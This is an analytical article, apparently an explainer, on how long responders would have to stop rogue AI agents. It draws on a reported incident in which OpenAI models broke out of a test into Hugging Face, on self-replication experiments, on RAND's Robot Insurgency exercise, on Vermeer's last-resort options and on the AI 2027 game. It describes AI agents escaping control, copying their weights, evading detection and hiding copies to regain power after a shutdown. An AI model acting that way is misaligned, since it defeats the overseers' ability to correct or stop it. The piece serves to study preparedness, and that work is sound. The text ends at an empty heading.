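# How much time is there to stop out-of-control AI agents? Response windows in scenarios, exercises and real incidents

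## What a response window is and what determines its length

Scenarios in which AI agents escape human control often assume that someone has to stop them within hours. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes agents as AI tools that can act on their own. They can write and run programs, send messages and move files. An agent is rogue when it takes actions that no person responsible for it authorised, whether or not it has hostile aims. Whether anyone really has to act within hours, and who that would be, is a practical question because in July 2026 OpenAI's own models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

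### What an agent needs in order to run

Every AI agent runs on a trained model, which consists of a very large file of numbers called weights. To run the model somewhere else, someone (or something) has to copy that file to another machine and start it there. The most capable models also need specialised chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so many users rent time on them from cloud providers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that even leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the computing power they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

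A developer can cut off an agent that relies on a model running on the developer's rented machines, but not one that has its own copy of the weights. Self-replication means setting up such a copy without human help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts it as complete only when the weights, the program code around them and the software they run on are all working on the new machine. Agents have done this in laboratory experiments. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), copies passed from machine to machine through three hops, and each needed nothing from outside after the transfer. In a few runs, the agent did not copy its own weights because it worked out that it could download the same model from a public site.

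### Degrees of loss of control

"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. Here it means that the people responsible for an AI system cannot reliably direct, limit or stop it, which is close to the wording of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by many governments, sets a much higher bar. Its 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and its 2026 edition that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Under these stricter definitions, there is no time for an easy response left to measure, because control counts as lost only once nobody can readily regain it.

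*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) addresses the disagreement over what counts as loss of control by dividing events into three degrees. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain, as when a coding agent deletes a database against instructions. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, with human extinction as the main example. The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of economic loss, a figure adapted from a US government risk assessment. Stix and colleagues would reserve the term "loss of control" for the two more severe degrees.

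The scale is based on severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun). Only persistence bears on response time. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage (eight were classed as Bounded and four as Strict). They used that one estimate for both quantities, so their chart contains no separate evidence about how long it would take to stop an agent. Damage is also only loosely related to how hard an agent is to remove. An agent could do two billion dollars of harm in an afternoon and be easy to switch off, while another that has harmed nobody yet could be hard to remove because it runs on thousands of machines.

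### The window and its parts

Writers on the subject tend to treat the time available loosely. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts industrial accidents, which unfold over hours or days, with AI failures that could spread across networks in minutes. But spreading in minutes is a different thing from becoming impossible to remove in minutes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs on a ladder that runs from isolated incidents up to the point where corrective measures no longer work, which suggests a slow decline and gives no hour at which it would be too late. A stricter definition is needed to compare such accounts:

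*response window = time of entrenchment − time of detection*

Entrenchment is the state in which removing the agent would be impossible, or far harder than at the start. Detection means recognition by someone able to respond. The time between the agent's first unauthorised act and that recognition is the detection lag, which shortens the response window by the same amount. If an agent needs fourteen days to entrench itself and someone notices it after one day, the window is thirteen days. If they notice after thirteen days, the window is one day, and a scenario that starts at discovery will make the same agent look like an emergency of hours. If they notice on day twenty, there is no window. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over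 resources before anyone detects the risk.

A response succeeds only if it fits inside the window:

*attribution + decision + execution < response window*

Attribution means working out which system, run by whom, is behind an attack. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control from public information, argues that AI changes the investigator's question from "who?" to "what?", because the same traces could come from a misaligned system, a human who has hijacked one, normal operation in odd conditions, or a company staging AI behaviour for commercial reasons. Settling this takes time, but some responses don't have to wait for it. A company under attack can unplug a server without knowing what is attacking it, whereas a government has to know whose system is responsible before it can order a shutdown.

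How long a decision takes depends heavily on how much of it people have settled beforehand. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI decided after the July intrusion that its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff must pause the training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends going further for accidental failures, with automatic "circuit-breakers" modelled on the trading halts of stock exchanges. He expects a slower, graduated escalation against an AI system that is deliberately trying to undermine human control, because the heavier measures need authorisation at national level. He also acknowledges that some kinds of loss of control could happen too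 fast for humans to decide on a response.

Execution means carrying out what people have decided. The most urgent step is containment, which means stopping the agent from reaching more systems, and it comes before investigating or repairing the damage. Successful containment also gives responders more time, because an agent that cannot spread gets no closer to entrenchment while they investigate. But containment can miss copies of the agent. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant clones on scattered devices and start again once the restrictions are lifted.

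### Who could act

Five kinds of responder recur in the scenarios and incidents.

The developer can pause an agent in minutes if it is running on machines the developer controls. A cloud provider can switch off the machines it rents out, whoever's agent is on them, but no others. The organisation under attack may be the first to notice something wrong. It can disconnect systems and cancel passwords, but it can't shut down the machines the agent runs on. Network operators, the companies that carry internet traffic, can block connections between machines. This makes it harder for an agent to spread or coordinate, but doesn't stop a self-contained copy from running. Governments have the widest reach but usually the slowest procedures. They may also lack a clear legal power to intervene. Two members of the US House of Representatives proposed one only days after OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion,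 according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

Faster measures seem to reach fewer computers. The fastest affect only one company's, while those that would affect everyone's do enormous harm themselves. Gruetzemacher's most serious class includes shutting down power supplies and accepting catastrophic collateral damage. Officials would want to be very sure before doing that, and the time they take to become sure uses up the response window.

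### Spread, computing power and entrenchment

On the agents' side, the length of the window depends on assumptions about how fast the agents spread, how they get the computing power to run on, and when they count as entrenched. These assumptions are not always explicit in the scenarios.

The speed of spread is usually given as a doubling time, the time it takes the number of copies or infected machines to double. If an agent starts as one copy and the number doubles every day, there are 128 copies after a week, which a competent security team might hope to find one by one. If the number doubles every hour, there are about 16.8 million copies (2²⁴) after a day.

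That second number is doubtful, because every copy needs hardware to run on. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's AI chip capacity in January 2026 at just over 15 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If each copy took up one H100, the agents would exceed OpenAI's total during the twenty-first hour and need all the world's AI chips during the twenty-fourth. The stock of chips has grown since January, but even twice as many would allow only one more hour of doubling.

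One chip per copy is a crude rule, since a large model may need several chips and can then serve many agents at once. A calculation based on token output gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's chips could together produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (fragments of words) per second from a large openly available model. Shared among 16.8 million agents, that is roughly 30 to 1,200 tokens per second each, which is enough for them to work. Each further hour of doubling would halve that share. The calculation also assumes that the agents have taken over every chip in the world, but an agent doubling every hour would run out of machines it could get into long before then.

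So the supply of machines can matter more than the doubling time. In an invented example, 1,000 suitable machines are available to the agents at the start, and they can obtain 20 more each day, by theft or by paying. A population that starts on one machine and doubles every hour fills the first 1,000 in ten hours, then has to wait for new ones, and holds 1,200 on day ten. A population that doubles every day holds 1,024 on day ten and catches up by day eleven. Whether the difference in speed matters depends on how many machines the agents need to become entrenched. If they need 500, the faster population gets there in nine hours and the slower one in nine days. If they need 5,000, both get there on day 200.

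Some experimental evidence suggests that suitable machines are the harder part. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports a test in which an agent with full administrator access to machines with AI chips tried to set up copies of itself. It succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts when the copy could rely on a model running elsewhere, and in 22 when the copy also had to run its own model. The second rate is still high, and the agent did not have to break in first, so neither figure shows how fast copies would spread through real networks. The paper lists the density of machines with AI chips as one of the factors that would determine that speed.

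The assumption about entrenchment has the least support. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold even for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, which is easier to agree on than when it is too late for one.

### Stipulated, modelled and measured times

The times that appear in this field are of three kinds, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

A stipulated time is one that an author chose. In the Day After AGI exercises run by RAND, a US policy research organisation, participants play a committee of the National Security Council and receive a crisis scenario. The scenario's writer decides how far the crisis has gone when the meeting opens. Such an exercise can show a good deal about how officials use the time they have, but it cannot confirm that they would have that amount of time. OpenAI's half-hours are also stipulated, as targets the company set for itself.

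A modelled time is calculated, like the 24 hours in the doubling example, and is only as reliable as its inputs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is also a modelled time, because the company ran the monitors on records of the incident afterwards, knowing what had happened.

A measured time is one that somebody recorded. According to OpenAI's chronology, its agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI's own security alert came eight days later, on 19 July. That measurement applies to particular models under particular safeguards, and a laboratory result may cover only one step, such as copying the weights.

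Many estimates combine measured, modelled and stipulated figures. An author may start from a measured copying speed, use it to model a growth curve, and then declare the agents entrenched once they reach a number of machines chosen to suit the story. The resulting window looks precise but is effectively stipulated, because choosing a different number could change it from hours to weeks.

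## RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise and its study of last-resort options

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, a week passes between a deadly cyberattack and the news that rogue AI agents carried it out. By then the agents have spread around the world. The scenario assumes both the delay and the spread. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025. The exercise is part of RAND's Day After AGI series. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

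### How the exercise works

RAND was using the "Day After" exercise format long before today's AI agents existed. It first used the format to study nuclear proliferation, then adapted it in 1995 to information warfare, with an imagined conflict between Iran and the United States over a threat to Saudi Arabia. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers ran that exercise six times in about five months, revising it as they went. They wanted to refine their concepts and learn what senior people in government and industry thought of them.

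The AI version has a similar purpose but is less demanding. It lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players are told to assume a world much like today's.

In the first turn, the committee meets after a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and similar attacks have occurred worldwide, according to an intelligence assessment. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, one game week later, the committee learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems worldwide and have started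 to take control of factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown. The players then review their first-turn recommendations and decide what to do next.

RAND invited officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence community, but 33 of the 50 players across the four runs were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The rest were seven current or former principals and ten current or former government staff. The mix varied a lot between runs. All eleven players in the fourth run came from government, while the third run had one government staff member and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. When Smith and colleagues report that a point came up in every run, the fact that quite different groups raised it lends it some support, though it is weaker evidence of how a real committee would behave.

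### The week between the turns

The scenario doesn't explain how the agents spread or give a number of copies, a doubling time or any account of the chips the copies run on, so no one can work out a rate of spread from it. Suppose the agents hold a million machines by the second turn. If they started the week on one machine, their number must have doubled about every eight and a half hours. If they had quietly taken half a million machines before the attack on Los Angeles, one doubling in the whole week would be enough. Both cases fit the scenario but call for very different responses, because in the first the agents are on only a handful of machines for a few hours, while in the second the best chance to stop them had passed before the committee first met.

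The detection lag is missing too, because the scenario starts with an attack that is already global.

The players' decisions also don't appear to affect the spread. Smith and colleagues write that the scenario was developed in advance and that the crisis usually gets worse in the second turn. They made small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion, but agents will still be everywhere in the second turn whether a group spends the first on isolating suspect data centres or on military options against China. The exercise therefore cannot test whether action in the first hours would have worked.

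Many players thought that an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible, and Smith and colleagues attribute this to how far the agents had already spread in the scenario. The players may well be right about agents that have already spread that widely, but their judgement is not evidence that agents could do so in a week.

The exercise can't show how long a government would take to respond. Players learn who or what is responsible from a briefing at the start of the second turn. They have to decide within a two-hour session, choosing among courses of action that their imaginary staffs have already drafted, and they don't have to carry any of them out. The runs do record what players try to use in such a crisis and what they find missing.

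### What the players wanted

Above all, players wanted to know who was responsible for the attack. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that required a forceful response, including moves to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the agent spread further. A government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close help.

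Acting too quickly could therefore do serious damage. If an administration guessed wrong in the first few hours and moved forces towards Taiwan, it would make an enemy of the country whose help it needed most. Players also worried about further attacks and said the uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures, a pressure that in a real crisis would be strongest when officials had the least information.

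Players did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. They included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A government can take these steps without first working out who is behind an attack. If agents really can entrench themselves within hours, these are probably the only measures it could start soon enough. They can still be disruptive, since isolating a data centre also cuts off its ordinary customers.

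In all four runs players also wanted to shut down particular systems rather than everything at once. They quickly ran into practical difficulties:

- They did not know which cyber-physical systems (machines that software controls, such as robots and water pumps) were most at risk, or which infrastructure to unplug first. For want of anything better, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.
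- They doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown at all, and described the government's present ability to switch off such systems as poor.
- Many of the machines may come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate too.
- Some players thought that off switches would have to be physically built into the machines, because an agent that controlled the software might disable any other kind.

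Almost every item on the players' list depended on companies. The firms that make and run the machines would have to help shut them down, and officials would learn about an agent's behaviour only from the owners and operators of the networks it had entered. Identifying the agent and building countermeasures would require AI specialists, most of whom work in the private sector, so some players suggested a standing arrangement with the AI laboratories. Isolating a data centre would mean going through its operator, whether or not any law lets officials insist. The companies are making some preparations of their own, although not necessarily for this kind of crisis. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported in October on the industry's planning for worst cases.

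Other requests were for things that are hard to improvise. Players in every run wanted international cooperation, including a back channel to China set up in advance. In one run they noted that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need a secure way to talk to anyone. Players also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. At least some players in each run thought that defending against AI attacks would require AI, and asked for a plan to keep AI research going during the crisis. That is hard to reconcile with the wish to isolate data centres, because the defenders' models run in data centres too.

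Players agreed that they would have needed a detailed plan before the crisis, whoever had caused it, and that the United States had neither worked out such a plan nor built the means to carry it out. This is the exercise's most solid finding because it doesn't depend on how much time the players had. A government with no list of what to switch off, and no arrangement with the companies that could do it, will be slow whether it has a day or a month.

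### Options for an agent that is already everywhere

In the second turn of every run, players wanted to attack the rogue agent but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who co-wrote the report on the exercise, examined the extreme options in a separate paper the following month. He told Vox, for its article *How to kill a rogue AI*, that people offer wild options as though they were viable.

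Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines what three of these options would require. He chose them because they might reach the whole world and because the United States might be able to use them alone and quickly. He left out cutting the power to data centres and dividing networks into separate sections, which work only locally.

Vermeer starts late in the crisis, when the rogue AI has spread around the world or is about to, and the authorities have already established that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. Detection and attribution are therefore over, and the response window has closed or is about to. He also assumes that any action has to happen "on a very short timescale", but doesn't say whether that means hours or days.

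### An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. The first and fastest part of the pulse matters most for computers. It creates high voltages in anything that conducts electricity, and its field peaks at 50,000 volts per metre. That would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, possibly enough to destroy the small components connected to it. Beyond a certain size, a bigger bomb doesn't produce a much stronger field.

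The strong part of the pulse covers a fairly small area. The warhead generally has to explode at an altitude below 100 kilometres for the pulse to reach peak strength on the ground, and only about 100,000 square kilometres beneath it will receive more than three-quarters of the peak. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

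The explosions could not all happen at once. Each one disturbs the atmosphere that generates the pulse, so there has to be a gap before the next, and nobody knows how long. If the gap were ten minutes and the explosions happened one at a time, 150 of them would take about 25 hours. Explosions on opposite sides of the world could presumably happen at the same time, which would shorten this considerably. Vermeer still thinks that few if any other methods would let one country produce a global effect so quickly.

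But the pulse might not disable the AI's chips. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded by their construction. The electricity grid is an easier target than the chips because long wires pick up more of the pulse than short ones. The attack might shut down the AI by cutting off its power, but it would also cut off everyone else's, and an AI that had shielded robots or stored backups might recover sooner than the people fighting it. Vermeer sees no practical way to determine the effects in advance without setting off a real pulse.

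The danger of nuclear war is just as serious. Other nuclear powers would see American warheads exploding over their territory as the start of a first strike. To prevent retaliation, the United States would have to convince them of the explosions' real purpose, and a government acting within hours would not have time to do that. Vermeer suggests that if the authorities knew which data centres the agent was using, they could cut the power to those instead.

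### Shutting down the internet

Turning off the internet would stop a rogue AI from copying itself to new machines and from coordinating its existing copies. But the internet has no central switch. Vermeer considers three ways to disable it.

One option is to interfere with routing. Networks use the border gateway protocol to tell each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest carriers, known as Tier 1 networks, all withdrew their routes at the same time, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government would have to control almost all of these carriers at once, but many are based in other countries and there is no published list of them. Monitoring systems would also detect such a large change and might reverse it automatically. The shutdown could be quick once the government controlled the carriers, but Vermeer lists that speed as an assumption. A newer security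 layer for routing depends on five regional registries, which might be easier to attack, but too few networks use it.

Another target is the domain name system, which turns a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. The system's top level consists of 13 root servers, which are run by 12 organisations and copied at nearly 2,000 locations. Vermeer thinks this may be the more workable approach, because nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers keep local copies of the information, so most lookups would fail only after about a day.

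That day is the clearest estimate of speed in Vermeer's paper. How much it matters depends on how fast the agents spread. Agents that doubled daily would double only once before the stored records expired, but agents that doubled hourly would run out of machines to take over well before the lookups failed. In either case, a capable agent could use numerical addresses directly instead of names, which people would find much harder.

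The third approach is to physically disable internet exchanges and cables. Internet traffic passes through more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Cutting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it impossible on any useful timescale. But traffic is so unevenly distributed that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. By one estimate, 50 to 70 per cent of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in a single county in Virginia. The remaining traffic could still travel by satellite or over large companies' private links, so the agents would be slowed but not cut off.

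Shutting down the internet would disrupt industrial control systems, payments, public safety, traffic control and the armed forces, and the damage would grow the longer the shutdown lasted. None of the three approaches removes any copies of the agent, so responders would still have to find and delete them without the internet to coordinate their work.

### Software to hunt the agent

Vermeer's remaining option is to release software to combat the rogue AI. In one version, which he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, "digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. In the other, "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the agent and delete them. This is the only one of his options meant to get rid of the agent rather than slow it down or destroy the equipment around it.

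Both kinds of software would have to break into computers and stay there. Vermeer thinks it reasonable to assume they could, since a rogue AI that had spread around the world would already have shown how. This assumption looks less speculative now than when he wrote, because AI agents in laboratories have since set up working copies of themselves on other machines. It is less clear that either kind of software would win. The vermin would have to change themselves faster than the rogue AI could eliminate them. A hunter would have to defeat an adaptable opponent while remaining under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict, because the restrictions that keep it under control could also make it lose.

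The hunters would have a major advantage because they could openly use whole data centres, while a rogue AI has to gather computing power from machines it has broken into, often against resistance. If strength depends on computing power, this advantage might make up for the restrictions. It is also a reason not to shut down those data centres in the first hours.

Vermeer expects this option to damage infrastructure less than the others would. But vermin that fill a machine with useless work would also keep its owner from using it, and a hunter that escaped control would be a second rogue agent. An off switch for the hunter would help, but the first agent might find the switch and use it.

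He gives no estimate of how long such software would take to build. If it already existed, someone could release it within hours. If not, designing it during the emergency would leave hardly any time to check that it would stay under control, the requirement he is least sure anyone can meet.

### Whether haste would help

Speed would help most with an internet shutdown, which contains the agent better when it has reached fewer machines. But early on, officials would also have the least evidence that the agent was dangerous enough to justify the harm a shutdown would cause. Using an electromagnetic pulse quickly would mainly raise the chance of nuclear retaliation. Releasing agent-hunting software early would help only if someone had already built and tested it.

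Vermeer suggests combining the three, starting with hunting software, then restricting the internet, and using the pulse only as a last resort. He doubts that even this would be enough. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread around the world, which makes prevention essential. Somani and colleagues recommend one relevant measure, better protection of model weights, which would help keep agents dependent on computers that their developer can switch off.

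His other main conclusion was that the need for speed ruled out any strategy in which countries and companies had to start coordinating from scratch, leaving only drastic actions that one government might take alone. If they had coordinated in advance, they could respond locally, regionally and nationally at the same time, with much less damage. More time during the crisis would presumably have a similar effect, because they could make some of those arrangements then. The options therefore look as bad as they do partly because of the assumption that everything must happen very fast. A government that believed it had only hours might take one of these drastic actions when cutting off individual data centres over a few days would have been enough.

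### Exercises as evidence about time

Rich Girven, who works on RAND's series of exercises, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". When he wrote, the team had run 52 exercises across nine scenarios. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of its simulations in the hundreds. Smith and colleagues say that it is unclear how a loss of control would happen, and that they chose to emphasise the risk because people so often describe the potential harm as very large. They use games because the problem is poorly understood and they want to learn what decision-makers would need to know.

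That is a reasonable defence, because an exercise with an unrealistic timeline can still show that nobody has a list of systems to shut down.

A time or speed written into the script can later be mistaken for a finding. Smith and colleagues explain, for example, that players wanted plans for international cooperation because it would be hard to arrange on the scenario's short timelines. The wording is careful, but a reader who remembers only that officials need faster diplomacy has unknowingly adopted the scenario's assumption about time. Girven reports that players of Two Moonshots, another exercise in the series, felt the need for a "capability to act on compressed timescales". This is unsurprising, because in that scenario China announces a plan to reach AGI within twelve months while an American company claims to have done so already.

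A more recent report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), goes further. It draws on 26 games about economic disruption, and its summary states that disruption from AGI "could outpace every tool the government currently has". The evidence is that players in nearly every game warned of workers losing their jobs very quickly, so the summary turns the players' concern into a claim about how fast the disruption would be. Vox's article on Vermeer's work similarly describes a hypothetical rogue AI "quickly" copying itself across servers before slow-moving humans can shut it down, although Vermeer did not estimate the speed of copying and assumed that the AI had spread or soon would.

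We could learn more about response windows from an exercise in which the players' first decisions changed what they faced in the second turn, and the time between turns varied from a few hours to several weeks. Smith and colleagues suggest future runs with faster attribution or better-protected infrastructure, which might show how much each helps. The designers would still need to get a rate of spread from a source outside the game.

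## Exercises in which shutdown came too late: the AI 2027 game and the IST exercises

In a game run by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, the players' choices affect what happens next, whereas the players in RAND's exercise could not change how far the agents spread. In one run of the game, the players lost even though they shut down AI worldwide.

Well-known AI thinkers and former government officials attended that run in Washington, D.C., and one participant later recounted it. The AI went rogue so openly that the players could not have hoped for a clearer warning. They shut it down internationally and unplugged all the servers, but this took a few months, and by then a very capable copy was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that the copy would outmanoeuvre everyone and regain power.

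### How the game keeps time

The game uses the scenario in *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its models become so good at AI research that they speed up their own development, leading to superintelligence, AI that is smarter than humans in every way. When Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

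A game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, according to the AI Futures Project, which has run the exercise more than 30 times. It starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen its weights. Most games end with superintelligence. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI. He rolled dice to determine its values, and it grew more capable each round. A round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months.

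The "few months" that the shutdown took in Washington are therefore about one round of play. That figure may reflect the length of a round as much as anyone's judgement of how fast governments can act, and a game with such long rounds is poorly suited to comparing a shutdown in three days with one in three weeks. It is also unclear from the participant's account when the copy escaped. A shutdown within a week would have been fast enough if the copy got out in the second month, but not if it got out on the first day.

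The players judged that the hidden copy would win, but they did not see it happen. No game of this kind can check that judgement, because a person has to play the AI. Adler points out that his own plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's. The result also depends on what the designers assume about governments. In another game, the American government was far more alarmed and competent than the designers expect it to be, and the humans won easily by pausing AI development, but the AIs won when China was the alarmed and competent government instead.

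### Why one hidden copy might be enough

The players' verdict rests on an argument with four steps:

1. An AI far more capable than people copies itself to machines that its developer doesn't control.
2. A few machines are enough to preserve it, and a shutdown of the known data centres misses them.
3. From there it regains power by manipulating people, by hacking, or with technology that nobody has thought of.
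4. Shutting down the data centres after the escape therefore only delays it.

The third step matters most, because it requires an AI so superior that it can overcome the rest of the world from almost nothing. Nobody would expect five computers running the equivalent of a good human hacker to do that while every security service was looking for them. How fast the AI spreads makes no difference here, and it could stay on the same five computers for a year.

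If AI does have such superhuman ability, it is entrenched as soon as it escapes, and even a response within an hour would be too late. People would have to act after the first warning sign and before the first outside copy is complete.

That period could be fairly long. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the weights of one model, Agent-3, take up about 10 terabytes. After China steals an earlier model, OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections, so that a similar theft would take over three months. That implies a transfer speed of at most about 1.3 megabytes per second, roughly that of a slow home connection. The three months are an assumption of the scenario, but the same arithmetic would apply to an AI trying to copy itself out. If it could compress its weights to a quarter of their size, it would need about three weeks. Limits on outgoing traffic can thus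 give a developer weeks to notice a transfer, provided that the AI has no other way out.

But the developer may have no reason to look. In *AI 2027*, officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for any data centre where something suspicious is detected. The dangerous model, Agent-4, doesn't try to escape, because it will get to design its own successor as long as people trust it. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) summarises one of the scenario's two endings, "Slowdown", in which OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 has the wrong goals and shuts it down. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), Max Harms finds that ending full of "wildly optimistic miracles" and considers only the other ending, "Race", realistic. On his view, people would have months to act and would probably waste them.

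The AI Futures Project's recommendation also focuses on the time before any escape. In its *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040.

### If the AI is not superhuman

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs with roughly human abilities could still be dangerous because they might come to outnumber humans and command more resources. A few hidden copies of such an AI would have neither advantage. They would have to obtain chips, money or human help, and each attempt would give investigators another chance to find them. The search could therefore take weeks without the situation becoming hopeless.

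In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, a model close to the best human experts at research engineering, could hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. The scenario adds that how well Agent-2 would do "as weeks roll by" is unknown and in doubt.

Hiding a copy is also much easier than running one. Ten terabytes of weights fit on one large hard drive, but running the model at full precision would mean holding them in the memory of AI chips. That would take about 125 of Nvidia's H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, or 16 typical servers. A cut-down version would need fewer. Sixteen servers are easy to overlook in normal times, but they would be much more conspicuous after a worldwide shutdown, when hardly any others would be running.

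A weaker AI might still become superhuman while in hiding. David Krueger, the AI researcher and participant who described the Washington game, has argued in an online discussion that an escaped rogue AI could keep improving itself unless people find or contain every copy. He also wants developers to rule out an escape with very high confidence, rather than just consider it unlikely.

The demand for proof is reasonable if one copy is enough. Self-improvement on a few computers is less plausible. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, make research only about 50 times faster, because they are short of computing power for experiments. An escaped copy with 16 servers would have far less computing power, so it would do better to wait until people switched the data centres back on.

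### Could other AIs stop it?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives one side enormous new powers while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly where they are. He argues that if technology could cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, as the scenario supposes, people would presumably also have much better defences, including AI of their own. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, replied in the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that Buterin wants individuals to have loyal AI on their own computers, but in the Race ending humanity never works out how to make such AIs.

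So the disagreement is partly about whether defenders would have AI they could trust. In the Washington game, the defenders had no AI running because they had unplugged every system that might have been able to compete with the rogue one. The participant lists this among the reasons they lost. Smith and colleagues reported that the RAND players had faced a similar conflict, because they wanted both to isolate data centres and to use AI for defence.

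Some people expect trustworthy AIs to win such a contest. One argument for this rests on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that AIs on the human side could copy any strategy a rogue AI might use. The side with more resources would then have the advantage, so a rogue running on a few hidden computers would be badly outmatched. According to the account of the game, however, the defending AIs would have to be about as capable as the rogue and free to act at superhuman speed. They might lose if people restricted them to simple, predictable instructions. But giving them that freedom would mean handing them a great deal of power, perhaps indefinitely, in case a rogue was still hiding.

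The rogue AI's methods are also open to doubt. A player in the game that China led reported that the AIs could effectively take over by persuasion early on, once everyone important relied on AI advisers, but wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. It would also be harder for an AI to become a trusted adviser if it had to work from hiding after a war against AI that everyone remembered.

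Nobody has settled how much ability would be enough. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building emergency brakes, but that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

### The IST exercises

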